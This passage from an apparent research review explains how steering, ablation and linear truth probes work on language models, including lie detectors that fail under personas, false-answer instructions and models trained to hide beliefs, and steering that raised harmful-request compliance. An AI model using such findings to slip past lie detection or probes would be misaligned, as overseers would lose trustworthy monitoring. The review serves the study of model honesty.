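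Ablation tests whether the output depends on the property, while steering tests whether changing the property changes the output. Rocchetti and Ferrara illustrate steering in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models* with the sentence "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping". If we hide the verb, the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are". We then move the hidden state at "cat" to the plural side of the direction for grammatical number. If "are" becomes more likely, the model was using number to choose the verb.

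A projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose plural nouns have projections around 12 and singular nouns around 8. Ablation sets both to 0, which is far outside the normal range for nouns, so the output may get worse just because the hidden state is unusual. Setting every projection to the average, 10, removes the same information with less disruption.

### Removing everything a linear probe can find

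After we ablate one direction, a new probe can often still predict the property. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that several directions may each capture part of the property, and introduces iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from every hidden state, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until the probe does no better than chance.

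The earlier two-dimensional example shows why one step may not be enough. The class averages were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the best probe, with weights (1, −0.9), was 99% accurate. Removing that probe's direction leaves only variation along (0.9, 1), where the averages still differ, so a new probe is still 69% accurate. Removing the direction of the difference between the averages instead leaves only the second entry, which has the same distribution in both classes, so accuracy drops to 50% in one step.

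*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this shortcut on gender in word vectors. One projection based on the class averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 repeated projections, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. The repeated projections did better on a standard test of biased word associations, but most of their effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so those effects may come from damage to the vectors. *Shielded Representations* (2023) also warns that every projection shortens the vectors until they eventually reach zero, which happens at the second step in the two-dimensional example.

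In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech by removing them from its hidden states and measuring how much its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it changed the predictions. Such a test should also remove the same number of random directions for comparison, because removing dozens of directions can damage the predictions whatever those directions represent.

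Iterative projection removes only the information about a property that a linear probe can find, although Rocchetti and Ferrara describe it as complete removal. The model's later layers are nonlinear and may be able to recover the property from what remains. If the output doesn't change after projection, the model may be using a form of the information that the procedure left in place.

### Comparing with random directions of the same size

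Adding any large enough vector to a model's hidden states will change what it writes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, steered Gemma-3-27B along a direction for how much it prefers a task. When the added vector was up to 5% as long as a typical hidden state, at most 4% of the responses were incoherent. With a vector 7% as long, 11% were incoherent, and with one 10% as long, 97% were. Researchers therefore compare the effect of a steering vector with that of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens.

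An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, compares the effect of steering towards a task with the effect of random directions. When the model chose between two tasks, steering towards one raised its chance of being chosen by about 17 percentage points. Random directions changed it by −0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The steering effect was modest but more than seven standard deviations from the random average.

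Comparison with a random direction is a fairly easy test to pass, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model uses. Comparison with a direction for an unrelated concept, or one fitted to shuffled labels, is a harder test. A direction that passes may still affect other properties, as when steering along one semantic axis shifts related ones.

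Venkatesh and Kurapath used random directions to argue that steering doesn't identify a unique direction. They computed steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and formality, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and added random vectors at right angles to them. The trait scores changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But we would also expect a small change if random vectors have little effect by themselves.

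In their second comparison, the difference of means and the first principal component for sentiment in Llama pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the sentiment scores they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that very different vectors steer equally well, but comparing the two only with each other can't rule out that neither changed the sentiment much.

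### Why a failed intervention settles little

If steering has no effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied this by taking the model's final step, which normally turns the last hidden state into predictions, and applying it to earlier layers. Each layer's score was how often the correct next word ranked first.

In Gemma-2-2B, this score was zero at layer 15 of 26 for all five kinds of question tested, including arithmetic and sequences such as days of the week. But when a small neural network first adjusted the hidden states, the correct word ranked first more than 70% of the time, so the hidden states already contained the information. Steering worked in the late layers but had little or no effect in the middle of the model.

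Billa then compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers. In each of five models, a concept's highest score at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 for continents, but typically changed it by less than 0.01 for concepts involving odd and even numbers.

The score measures how close a hidden state is to producing a particular next word, so it is well suited to predicting changes in that word. It may be less useful for behaviours that develop over a whole response, though Billa's test on refusals succeeded at the middle layer. Billa is wrong to infer from a low score that the model encodes the concept nonlinearly, because the concept could lie along a single direction that the final step doesn't use.

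The preference direction in Gemma-3-27B shows how much the choice of layer can matter. The earlier report found a 17-point effect using the probe from layer 31, where the preferences were easiest to read. Gilg and colleagues later steered at layer 23, chosen by trying several layers on 50 pairs of tasks. On 150 other pairs, the chance that the model chose the steered task rose from 0.01 with the strongest negative push to 0.99 with the strongest positive push. A random direction still had no effect. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the layer is the most likely explanation for the larger effect, because steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26.

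Interventions can fail for other reasons. The model may have copied the information to other tokens before the layer where the researcher intervenes, or it may represent the same information along several directions. Gilg and colleagues found several preference probes at right angles to each other, all of which worked. The property may also already be near its maximum. When Gilg and colleagues steered the preference for only one of two harmless tasks, lowering it reliably changed the model's choice, but raising it had only a small effect, probably because the model already rated most such tasks highly.

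### When steering backfires

An average effect can hide many individual failures. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Its experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions. One set tests for short-sightedness, for example by offering a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

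For each behaviour, Braun paired each of 250 questions once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two hidden states at layer 13. Braun then measured how much adding this vector changed the gap between the two answers' scores on 500 new questions.

The average effect was positive, but steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that repeated samples of 200 to 500 pairs gave almost identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99, so too little training data does not explain the failures.

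Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. One is how closely the difference within each pair aligns with the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4), each of length 5. Their average is (3, 0), which has length 3 because the second entries cancel. The cosine similarity between each difference and the average is 3/5, or 0.6. Whenever all the differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is the steering vector's length divided by that shared length.

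The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences within each set were about equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

The other measure, d′, is the distance between the class averages along the steering direction, relative to the spread within the classes:

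d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √[(variance₊ + variance₋) / 2]

In the two-dimensional example, d′ is 2 along the difference of means. For behaviours with a higher d′, steering had larger average effects and backfired on fewer questions. Both d′ and the average cosine had statistically significant correlations with steering success.

Braun also plotted the hidden states along the directions found by LDA and logistic regression, where even the least steerable behaviours showed almost no overlap between the classes. This is weak evidence that a probe can read these behaviours perfectly when steering fails, because the plots contain the same 1,000 hidden states that trained the classifiers. Each state has 4,096 entries, so classes assigned at random could have looked just as separate.

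Changing the training prompts didn't make steering reliable. Braun tried seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type was consistently better. For every type, steering backfired on 29% to 43% of the test questions.

Prompts with instructions made the individual differences agree much more closely, so agreement alone doesn't guarantee reliable steering. Agreement may have increased because an instruction repeated in every example adds the same component to every difference, even if the behaviour has no consistent direction. The two measures can help identify behaviours that will probably be hard to steer, but the evidence comes from single-token answers by one model released in 2023.

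### A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how long a direction keeps its meaning. They worked at Google DeepMind and mainly used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Their questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "yes" was correct as often as "no". They filled in each answer in turn, took the hidden state at that word, and trained a logistic regression to separate true answers from false ones. To follow the probe through a conversation, they calculated

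margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)]

A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate false answers as more factual than true ones.

In the first experiment, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After two example questions, the margin on new questions became negative. The same happened with a probe for ethical answers, and with both probes in Qwen3-14B. One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is usually also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to separate true from false answers in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

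They then gave Gemma two conversations that it had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive for general science questions, but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions answered correctly | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
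|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Context presented as fiction also had much less effect. The margins hardly changed when Gemma's side of the conversation contained a story about a civilisation inside the sun.

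### Has the probe failed, or has the model changed?

The probe still worked on general facts in the same conversations, so it hadn't stopped working on long texts. The model's answers had also become wrong, which suggests that something in the model had changed and the probe was detecting the change.

The model had not necessarily lost its knowledge. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. In the chakras conversation, one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, moved the margin most of the way back, but not above zero. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the hidden states adapt to the role the model is playing.

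Rather than truth alone, the probe may have measured something like "the right answer for this speaker", which matches the truth in ordinary conversations. Training on opposite-day prompts rules out only one version of this, where the speaker works out the real answer and reverses it. A character who believes in chakras has no reason to work out the real answer.

A useful test would train a new probe on hidden states from both early and late in such conversations, then try it on conversations about other topics. If the new probe still separated true from false answers, the model would have kept that information and the original probe would have used the wrong direction. The chakra questions suit this test better than the consciousness ones, because whether a model has experiences is disputed. A lie detector's scores would be wrong under either explanation.

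The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token before the answer, that made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to the chakra questions without an earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, steering along the same direction made it more likely to say "no". On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect with and without the conversation, so testing it in one long conversation isn't enough to predict its effect in another.

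### A preference probe tested under different personas

Whether a reversal counts as a failure depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. A fact stays true whoever is speaking, but preferences differ between characters, so a preference probe's output should change when the model takes on a new persona. If a model prefers mathematics, a probe could predict its choices just by detecting mathematics. Gilg and colleagues used the change in preferences between personas to separate valuing a task from recognising its topic.

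They repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks and let the model choose which to complete. From the choices, they calculated a utility μ for each task. The project's earlier report gives the formula:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so if A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the model chooses A about 84% of the time. A linear probe was then trained on 4,000 tasks to predict a task's utility from the hidden state at the end of its prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the probe was tested on a whole topic left out of its training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model did worse.

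The more revealing tests kept the task the same and changed what the prompt said the model liked. When prompts such as "you adore cheese" changed the model's choices, the probe's scores for the relevant tasks also changed (correlation about 0.95). When prompts gave the model two conflicting preferences, such as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious, the correlation was 0.88. Gilg and colleagues also wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether the last sentence expressed a liking or a dislike for something. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the matching task had the largest change in score among 50 tasks.

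The researchers also compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, each followed by a response that carried it out. With no persona, Gemma's probe scored the harmful ones 4.52 lower on average. When the prompt described an evil character, it scored them 1.15 higher. For the text-embedding probe, the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01 but did not reverse. This suggests that Gemma's probe detects more than the content of the request. However, the reversal didn't occur in Qwen, or in Gemma when the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's request instead of the response.

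The preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, although its training used no truth labels. In Gemma the two groups differed by 1.9 standard deviations, and the difference reversed to −1.84 when the prompt described a compulsive liar. This resembles the reversals in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments and raises the possibility that some truth probes partly measure which statements the model's current character favours. The reversal alone isn't strong evidence of valuing, because an instruction to lie also reversed the text-embedding probe's scores.

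Evidence that one direction works across personas is mixed. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. This is weak, but better than the −0.15 that would result from predicting the assistant's preferences for every persona. In the earlier report, a similar probe read at a different token scored −0.16 on a sadistic character with the same name, so the result seems to depend on the details of the method.

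Steering gives clearer evidence in Gemma. Across six personas, pushing one task up and the other down moved the chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95. Steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so the direction doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. Gilg and colleagues leave open the possibility that the vector works partly by drawing attention to a task. Steering also affected ordinary requests, where it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful ones from 0% to 65%.

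In Qwen, the same methods produced no comparable change in choices, even though its preferences were easier to read than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering at a single layer may work differently in Qwen because it sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. When they fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic instead of describing the character in a prompt, a probe trained on the default assistant was almost useless on the sadist, and vice versa.

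## Truth and negation: why one direction is not enough

A truth probe should score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" as true, but early probes often got negated sentences wrong. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested a neural network that other researchers had trained on the hidden states of affirmative statements, and it failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, saw the same failure with linear probes, but a probe they trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics.

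*How well do truth probes generalise* raises the possibility that the affirmative probes had learned to detect close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe for association would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. A classifier that sees only the words can fail in the same way. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), one such classifier memorised pairs of cities and countries from affirmative statements and then classified only 35% of the negated versions correctly, because adding "not" reverses the label of every pair.

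### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation that most later work starts from. They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and negated each one. They then took the hidden state at the final full stop in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They approximated each hidden state as

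h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the topic's average, calculated separately for affirmative and negated statements, so it accounts for both the topic and the presence of "not". The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but its sense is reversed for negated ones, where it points towards the false statements.

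Although its name may suggest polarity, t_P tracks the product τ·p. This product is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So t_P tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not", and a direction for association would behave the same way.

### Why a probe trained on affirmative statements fails

Suppose we train a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements. Relative to μ, the true ones lie at t_G + t_P and the false ones at −t_G − t_P, so apart from its length the probe's direction is

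t_A = t_G + t_P

A true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P. Its score is

(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The cross terms cancel, so this holds even if the two directions are not perpendicular. If t_P is longer than t_G, the score is negative and the probe classifies true negated statements as false. If they have the same length, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_G is longer, the probe still classifies negated statements correctly, but by a smaller margin than affirmative ones.

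With t_G = (0, 1) and t_P = (2, 0), the probe's direction is (2, 1), and the scores are:

| Statement | Position relative to μ | Score along t_A | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−2, −1) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (−2, 1) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe misclassifies every negated statement, even though t_G separates true from false perfectly. Training on affirmative sentences did not favour t_G, because in those sentences the two directions always agree and t_P gives the stronger signal.

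Negated statements in the training data remove the ambiguity. Half the difference between the true and false averages is (2, 1) for the affirmative statements and (−2, 1) for the negated ones. The mean of these two vectors is (0, 1), which is t_G, and half the difference between them is (2, 0), which is t_P. Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions by least squares, which gives the same answer when the data are balanced.

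They then tested the directions on topics left out of the fitting. The direction t_G was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was accurate for affirmative statements but wrong on almost all negated ones. They also ran a principal component analysis on the average positions of true and false statements for each topic, without labels for negation. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with t_G, and the second had a similarity of 0.93 with t_P. Adding statements with "and" and "or" produced no prominent third component.

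This is good evidence that two directions are important, but weaker evidence that there are only two. The first two components explained somewhat more than 60% of the variance in those averages. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it did not generalise to other topics. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth within a single topic, and they balanced the topics in their training data to keep such features out of t_G.

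One could describe the same plane with t_A and its negated counterpart, t_G − t_P, as axes. Bürger and colleagues preferred t_G and t_P because true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but hardly at all along t_P. One possible reason is that the model has no stored association between two arbitrary numbers.

### The classifier

Bürger and colleagues turned this into a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It works in four steps:

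1. Fit t_G on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements. Its weights give a direction for polarity itself.
3. Project each hidden state on these two directions, and multiply the projection on t_G by the square root of the number of tokens in the statement.
4. Train a second logistic regression on the two resulting numbers to predict truth.

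The polarity direction allows for the slightly different thresholds that affirmative and negated statements need. The square root corrects for statement length. In one set of science statements, the squared projection on t_G shrank roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but the data were noisy and Bürger and colleagues call the correction preliminary.

The classifier wastes information by not using t_P. If we knew a statement's polarity p, we could add p times its score along t_P to its score along t_G. In the example, the score of "Paris is not in Japan" would rise from 1 to 1 + (−1)(−4) = 5. Bürger and colleagues did not do this because it requires a reliable estimate of polarity. Such an estimate now looks feasible, at least for simple sentences. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), probes in the middle layers of several small models classified polarity perfectly, and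 most also worked in languages they had not been trained on.

Accuracy depended on how far the test moved from the training data:

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| Role-play replies | 95% | 79% |

On unseen topics, TTPD did no better than an ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements, so most of the improvement over the early probes came from the training data. The evidence for TTPD's extra steps comes from the other two tests, especially the one on role-play replies. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels, did worse than both methods in all three tests.

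### What 104 role-play replies can support

The role-play test used 26 scenarios, each in two versions. In one version of a typical scenario, an estate agent is selling a house without pests. In the other, the agent badly needs a sale and the house has hidden termites. A buyer asks about bugs, and the model writes the agent's answer. The model answered each version four times, and Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand into 49 clear lies, 55 clearly truthful replies, 41 ambiguous ones and 63 unusable ones. The 95% figure refers to the 104 clear cases.

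The reported uncertainty of 2 percentage points describes how much the result varied when the classifier was retrained on different samples of statements and tested on the same replies. If all 104 replies were independent, sampling alone would give a margin of error of about 4 points, and the margin must be larger because up to four replies come from the same prompt. The first author alone decided which replies were clear enough to count. Including the ambiguous replies lowers accuracy to about 90% for TTPD and 74% for logistic regression, but the ranking does not change.

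The methods differed mainly on the lies. TTPD detected 90% of them, while logistic regression detected 57% on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points between training runs. The sample supports the claim that TTPD was better and far more stable on these scenarios with this model, but it can't support a general detection rate of 95%.

We also can't tell from this sample whether TTPD detects lying or the situation that leads to it, because nearly all the lies came from prompts with a motive to lie and nearly all the truthful replies came from prompts without one. The informative cases are the honest replies given despite a motive. TTPD classified 90% of these correctly on average, which is encouraging, but there were only six.

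### The balance between the directions changes

According to the formula for the failure, |t_G|² − |t_P|², affirmative probes fail when t_P is at least as long as t_G. Whether this holds can vary between models and between layers of one model, so affirmative probes need not always fail.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared eight Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of Bürger's six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in the two smallest models, Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues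 conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction and that the early failures came from the models rather than the probes.

The test can't support that conclusion by itself. In the worked example, t_G is perfectly consistent, yet the affirmative probe gets every negated statement wrong. A probe that fails to transfer could therefore mean either that the model lacks t_G or that t_P is longer than t_G. Bao and colleagues counted failures on two topics in LLaMA2-13B-chat, but Bürger and colleagues found both directions in that model. For Llama-2-7B, there is evidence besides the transfer test. Whichever layer Bao and colleagues looked at, true and false statements were clearly separated only for Spanish translations, so that model may really have represented truth differently from topic to topic.

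Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, and results depend heavily on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both.

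The lengths of the two directions account for this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. Variance is proportional to squared length, so t_P was about twice as long as t_G, as in the worked example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each explained about a third. In later layers, t_G became dominant and t_P shrank. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as one stage in a transition across layers, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

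They also say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. That can't be right, because a probe for polarity would give all affirmative statements the same score and could not separate the true ones from the false. More plausibly, the early layers register whether Paris and France belong together, and later layers take account of the "not". None of these studies tested that order directly, for example by removing t_P early on and checking whether t_G still appears.

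The general direction also works in a larger and newer model. *Social Priors* (2026) describes fitting t_G by Bürger's method at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B, where it separated true from false perfectly among both affirmative and negated statements. The same direction, without refitting, had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements in 15 models, and fine-tuning did not degrade it. But at a threshold that accepted 1% of false statements as true, it classified only half of the true ones correctly in the typical model.

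### An axis found without labels

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a truth axis without fitting a classifier, by taking the first principal component of the differences within pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Swapping the two sentences of a pair leaves this axis unchanged, so the method needs only one label, to decide which end means "true". It still relies on some supervision, because someone had to write pairs in which exactly one sentence is true.

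Vicidomini applied it to 250 pairs of affirmative statements in each of 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The axis had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.88. A logistic regression on the full hidden states scored higher in every model, by 0.007 to 0.150. The axis therefore captures much of the readable information about truth, and how much it misses depends on the model.

The published numbers don't support Vicidomini's claim that, within each family of models, the gap shrinks as the model completes more of the facts correctly. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B completed slightly fewer facts correctly than the base version, 34% against 36%, but its gap was 0.007, compared with 0.098 for the base version. The larger of the two Granite models completed more facts correctly than the smaller one and had a slightly larger gap.

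The choice of token affects the gap more clearly. Vicidomini normally read the hidden state at a final full stop, which is the same in both sentences of a pair. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer ("star" or "planet"), and the average gap over six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked almost one-dimensional, but the axis partly reflected which word came last.

Only one of the 14 models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was also tested on negated statements. An axis derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.95 on the negated ones. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine similarity of −0.42. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, this similarity implies that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, so the derivation correctly predicts that the affirmative axis reverses on negated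 statements.

When the pairs included both polarities, the label-free method found t_P. Its main axis had a cosine of 0.96 with t_P and only 0.16 with t_G. The worked example gives the same result, because the differences are (4, 2) for affirmative pairs and (−4, 2) for negated ones, and the first entry is larger in magnitude in both. Vicidomini presents this as a success because t_P emerged without polarity labels. It is a warning for anyone hoping to find truth without labels, because the most prominent axis showed whether the claim would be true without its "not".

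### Statements that are neither true nor false

Every probe so far classifies statements as true or false, but a model may have no information either way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this case using statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They also included true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and used 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

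Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave TTPD and two other two-way probes an extra step that could return "neither" when the evidence for true or false was unclear. The probes still often labelled the invented statements true or false with confidence, and they transferred poorly between the three subjects. Probes trained on all three classes did much better, and the best was their own method, which uses every token instead of only the last.

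This is a serious weakness of two-way probes for someone who wants to know whether a model has any basis for a claim. We can learn less from the scores about whether t_G separates true from false, because they count mistakes on all three classes together and the two-way probes had no training examples of the third.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and infer that models don't encode truth and falsehood along one axis. This doesn't follow, because each direction separates one of three classes (true, false and invented statements) from the other two. Suppose the three classes are equally common, and true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3). True and false are exact opposites along the first entry. But the direction from the other two classes to "true" is (1.5, −1.5), and the one to "false"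 is (−1.5, −1.5), which is at right angles to it. Since the invented statements can produce the whole effect, the result shows that models represent them separately, but leaves open how true and false relate to each other.

### Is t_G a basic feature or a mixture?

Negated statements expose any feature whose correlation with truth reverses when "not" appears, but t_G will still include features that correlate with truth in both affirmative and negated statements.

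The algebra is the same as before. Suppose the part of the hidden state that depends on truth is really

τ·u + τ·c·v

where c is +1 in ordinary text and −1 when the model has instructions to say something false. If all the training statements are ordinary, fitting gives t_G = u + v. In a context with c = −1, a true statement scores |u|² − |v|², and the probe reverses if v is longer than u. What looked like a general truth direction was a mixture of two, and the training data could not have revealed it.

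Bürger has since found something very similar. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, collected 8,916 replies from three models, each checked by a human. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The paper also adds questions whose correct answer breaks a formatting instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model replies either "(13)" or "[11]".

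One probe was a logistic regression trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. This is the kind of data used to find t_G, but the probe did not use the full TTPD procedure. In Llama-3.3-70B it separated the characters' falsehoods from the assistant's truths with an AUROC of only 0.63. Putting the training statements into a chat format raised this to 0.90. But on the formatting questions the original and chat-format versions scored 0.07 and 0.11, which means they almost always gave the higher score to the wrong answer that followed the instruction. Seven of eight earlier kinds of probe also scored below chance on this test, and the eighth gave reversed results elsewhere.

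The remedy was also the same as for negation. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions whose prompts told the model to answer wrongly, so that following instructions no longer correlated with truth. The new probe scored 0.98 on the characters' replies, even when the true and false replies followed the same character prompt, and 1.00 on the formatting questions. The formatting score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove that confound. The character score is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

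There may be more such features. In Gemma 4 31B, another of the eight probes passed all three of the group's tests for known confounds, yet scored 0.17 when true and false replies shared a character prompt. Across 31 open-weight models, Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that detectors based on hidden states improved with model capability when a prompt led the model to lie, but all of them did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The task also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on counting statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on statements about five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so truth was readable there, but along a different direction.

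In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's representations of definitional, factual, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and of several kinds of lie. Probes trained on one of the five types of statement worked well on the others but poorly on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together worked on all the types of statement and lie.

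A direction that separates true from false in several subjects may just be a combination of directions specific to each one. If truth lay along (1, 0) for one subject and (0, 1) for another, (1, 1) would work for both, even though the model had no general truth feature. Ying and colleagues extracted five perpendicular directions, each of which worked across all their data. After removing these and others that several subjects shared, they still found directions that worked for one subject and were close to chance on the rest. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, along with many in between.

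Training also changes how these directions relate. Probes trained on factual, definitional, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. A direction measured in one version of a model may therefore mix the kinds of truth differently in another version.

Steering might show which directions the model uses, but the results conflict. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Most subject-specific directions slightly raised this ratio, while the general direction slightly lowered it, with changes of around 5% to 7%. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a strong effect from steering along TTPD's direction, which changed the probability of the correct answer, relative to a random control answer,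 by 0.41 standard deviations. The change was 0.44 for their own probe and 0.16 for a difference of means.

The two general directions were fitted to different data, which may explain the conflict. Ying and colleagues included sycophantic lies when fitting theirs, and their sycophancy-specific direction harmed factual answers even more than their general one. Bürger's t_G was fitted only to plain factual statements, so it has no sycophancy component and is better suited to factual questions.

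The evidence favours treating t_G as a mixture whose components depend on the training statements, the layer and the model. No set of tests could prove that t_G is basic, because a new context might always split it again, as instructions to answer falsely did. A mixture can still be useful for checking plain factual claims, since a probe for that purpose only needs a direction that holds for such claims. A lie detector, however, has to keep working in situations that its training data left out.

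## Probing without labels: consistency between harmful and safe statements

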